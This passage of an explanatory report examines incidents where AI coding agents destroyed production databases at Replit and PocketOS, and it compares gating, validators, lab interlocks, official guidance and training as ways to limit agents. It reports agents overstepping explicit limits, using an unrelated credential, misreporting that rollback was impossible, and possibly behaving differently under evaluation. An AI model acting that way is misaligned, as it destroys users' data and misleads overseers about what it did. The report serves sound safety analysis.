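Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Fortune (2025) describes it as a measure to protect live systems from changes, but it consisted only of instructions to the agent. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes the written directive: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and reports that Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze.

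The ungated interface was the database connection. Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so an agent working on a draft could change the live data. Lemkin's team had assumed that the databases were separate. The agent said it had run `npm run db:push`, which a filter for words like "delete" would have let through. On a separate test database, the same command could not have changed the live records.

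The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. According to an explanation quoted in The Stack, the rollback feature also covers database changes. The agent said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, but it was wrong about the rollback and may also be wrong about why it acted.

Replit's main remedy was to give apps separate development and production databases and restrict the agent to the development one by default. This protects the live data however the agent interprets its instructions. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans with users but can't change anything. SaaStr doubts that this amounts to an enforceable freeze.

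### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

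Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both told the agent to avoid destructive actions, but nothing enforced them. The rule the agent later quoted was also narrower than its purpose. It forbade destructive *git* (version-control) commands unless the user asked for them. A program that enforced this exact wording would have allowed the deletion, because deleting a storage volume is not a git command.

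The agent used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation.

Railway's account agrees on these points but differs on the choice of tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to one project and one environment, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens restrict where the holder can act, not what it can do there, so a token for managing web addresses in production might still have been able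 to delete production data.

Railway already had a safeguard against mistaken deletions. A person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request had no such window. This was a known property of the interface. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread about a volume another customer lost on 13 April, an employee explains that requests from programs bypass the window.

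For more than a day, PocketOS appeared to have lost three months of data. Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to have been deleted with it, and Crane restored a copy that was three months old. His customers had no booking records for people who were arriving to collect cars. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the missing data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

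Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs as well. The delay works equally well against an agent, a faulty script or a tired engineer. It does not require anyone to recognize the dangerous request in advance, but someone has to notice the loss within 48 hours.

Both companies have something to defend, but their accounts agree on the facts that matter most here. Crane concluded that a vendor's instructions to the model cannot be the only layer of safety. The two deletions support this conclusion, but they cannot show how often such instructions work, because nobody reports the cases in which the instructions prevented a deletion.

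### Instruments that keep the operators' interlocks

When an agent controls physical equipment through an existing control system, engineers can often leave the gates where they are. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) let an agent run a sputtering machine, which coats surfaces with layers a few nanometers thick. The agent wrote the machine's recipes and submitted them through 17 tools. On the first attempt, the mirrors' repeating layers were 20 percent off the intended thickness. After two rounds of measurement feedback, they were within 0.79 percent.

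Penkov and colleagues describe the agent as limited "by construction rather than by instruction". The agent has no safety logic of its own. Each key to the system carries a level of access, and the control software checks every command against that level. Commands that pass then reach the machine's interlocks by the same path as commands from the operators' panels, so an interlock that stops a person's action also stops the equivalent call from the agent. A separate controller runs the vacuum system, and the agent's workstation can read the vacuum's state but cannot change it.

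The interlocks carried over directly, but the feedback that operators get from the machine did not. Penkov and colleagues found several ways in which an agent could misjudge what had happened:

- A call returned successfully as soon as the software accepted it. If an interlock then refused the action, the refusal appeared only in the event log.
- The software silently discarded one wrongly formatted command, so the caller believed that a power supply was on when it was off.
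- The call to abort a run returned at once, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds.
- The list of active alarms stayed full until an operator reset it, so it could show alarms that had already ended.

In these cases the gate has the correct information and the agent does not. To correct this, the agent makes a second call after each command to read the device's state. If the connection drops during a command that changes something, the agent must also read the state before retrying, because the device may already have carried out the command.

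The interlocks protect the machine, but people are responsible for the quality of the process. For example, the operator applies written limits on how fast the power may rise and how long a run may last. Penkov and colleagues also did not test their safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. They cite a trapped-ion control system whose developers ran 1,932 attack scripts against its filter and found that attacks could evade the first stage, which examines code without running it. The filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts in a control set, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of false blocks could still be as high as about 0.5 percent.

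Du, Yin and colleagues give similar advice in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), based on their use of agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. They tell developers not to rely on the agent to enforce physical safety. If the equipment's firmware or control software does not already enforce a limit, the tool the agent calls must. An operator must be able to take over immediately. A busy device must reject further commands, which is an interlock in the strict sense.

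Du and colleagues also recommend replacing general tools with narrow ones. An agent that needs pictures of a sample should get a tool that takes pictures at given positions, not separate controls for the motors, shutter and detector. A designer can list what such a tool can do, so the list of gated actions can be complete again, but the agent becomes less flexible. They keep direct access to devices as an exception for setup and diagnosis. This access bypasses the narrow tools, so it needs its own conditions. Their recommendations rest on experience at one facility, and they did not compare the accident rates of different designs.

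### Official guidance

Government agencies have started to give similar advice for *operational technology*, the computers that control physical processes such as water treatment. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They ask operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a plant needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. The risks they list include attackers who manipulate an AI system into bypassing safety measures, models that become less accurate as a plant changes, and false alarms that distract operators.

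The agencies place language models mostly in a company's business networks, where they may analyze data exported from the plant. They expect mainly predictive models closer to the machinery, for jobs such as spotting early signs of a fault. Researchers have already moved language models closer to the machinery, as in the sputtering system, although a laboratory coating machine is not critical infrastructure.

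Six agencies went further in guidance on agents that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also warn about permissions that a system checks only at start-up, the pattern Rashidi described.

At PocketOS, the advice about access would have mattered more than the advice about tasks, because routine work in a test environment looks low-risk and the danger came from a token the agent could reach. The guidance uses invented scenarios as examples and includes no evaluation of how well any of the measures work.

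### Fixed rules, a model's judgment or training

Engineers disagree about where an agent's limits should mainly come from. Some favor fixed rules outside the model, some favor a second model that judges each action in context, and some favor training the agent itself to respect limits.

An advantage of fixed rules is that their protection does not depend on what the agent understands. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies them to recovery from faults in chemical plants. The language model proposes a recovery action, and a separate validator checks it against the plant's state and known limits. If the validator rejects the action, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a set number of failures, a conventional safety procedure takes over. The model never has the authority to act, and the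 plant's interlocks stay in place.

Using a validator to gate a language model's actions has a precedent in control engineering. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, point to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified safety controller can override a more capable but unverified one. In the agent's case, an operator can replace the language model with a newer one without having to prove the validator correct again.

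The validator can reject only what its rules or its simulation can detect. In an example from Vyas and colleagues, a rule checker accepts a new target temperature because it lies within the permitted range, although the cooling system is already at full power and cannot reach it. Simulating the plant would reveal the problem, but it takes longer than checking rules and requires somebody to describe each plant in detail first. Vyas and colleagues expect that description to be the largest burden. They argue for their design but report no performance figures.

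A model's judgment is most useful where nobody can write the rule in advance. In AuthorizationBench's forum task, the agent was allowed to read posts but not to reply, although the user had never said so. A programmer could forbid replies for this task but could not anticipate every such task. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the agent had exceeded its authorization in each run, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 runs. Gating is harder because their judge had a list of the unauthorized actions and a record of the whole run, whereas a gate has to decide before the action and usually without a list. Working gates have correspondingly higher error rates, as given earlier.

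Training has the widest reach of the three because a trained habit of staying within limits applies to every tool and stray token, including those no designer anticipated. An agent that had stopped to ask about the mismatched credential would not have needed a gate on Railway's interface. Rates of overstepping on AuthorizationBench ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent, so the rate is not fixed, though this does not show that training caused the difference.

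But no combination of model and harness in that test came close to zero. Good behavior in tests may also not carry over to real use. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may act differently during evaluation. And an agent can't follow an instruction it no longer has, as happened when the email agent lost its user's instruction.

The approaches can also work together. In the engineers' formula for the frequency of accidents, training lowers the number of demands, while rules and judges lower the probability that the gate fails. Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorized action in 19.2 percent of 10,000 tasks, and a gate misses a tenth of these attempts, so that about 192 go ahead. If training lowers the rate of attempts to 10.5 percent, the number that go ahead falls to about 105.

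The real gain could be smaller. Training may remove mainly the obvious attempts, which the gate would have caught anyway, and leave the subtle ones. If the gate then missed 18 percent of the remaining attempts, about 189 would go ahead, almost as many as before. Developers would miss this if they measured the agent and the gate separately, so they have to test the two together and retest whenever either changes.
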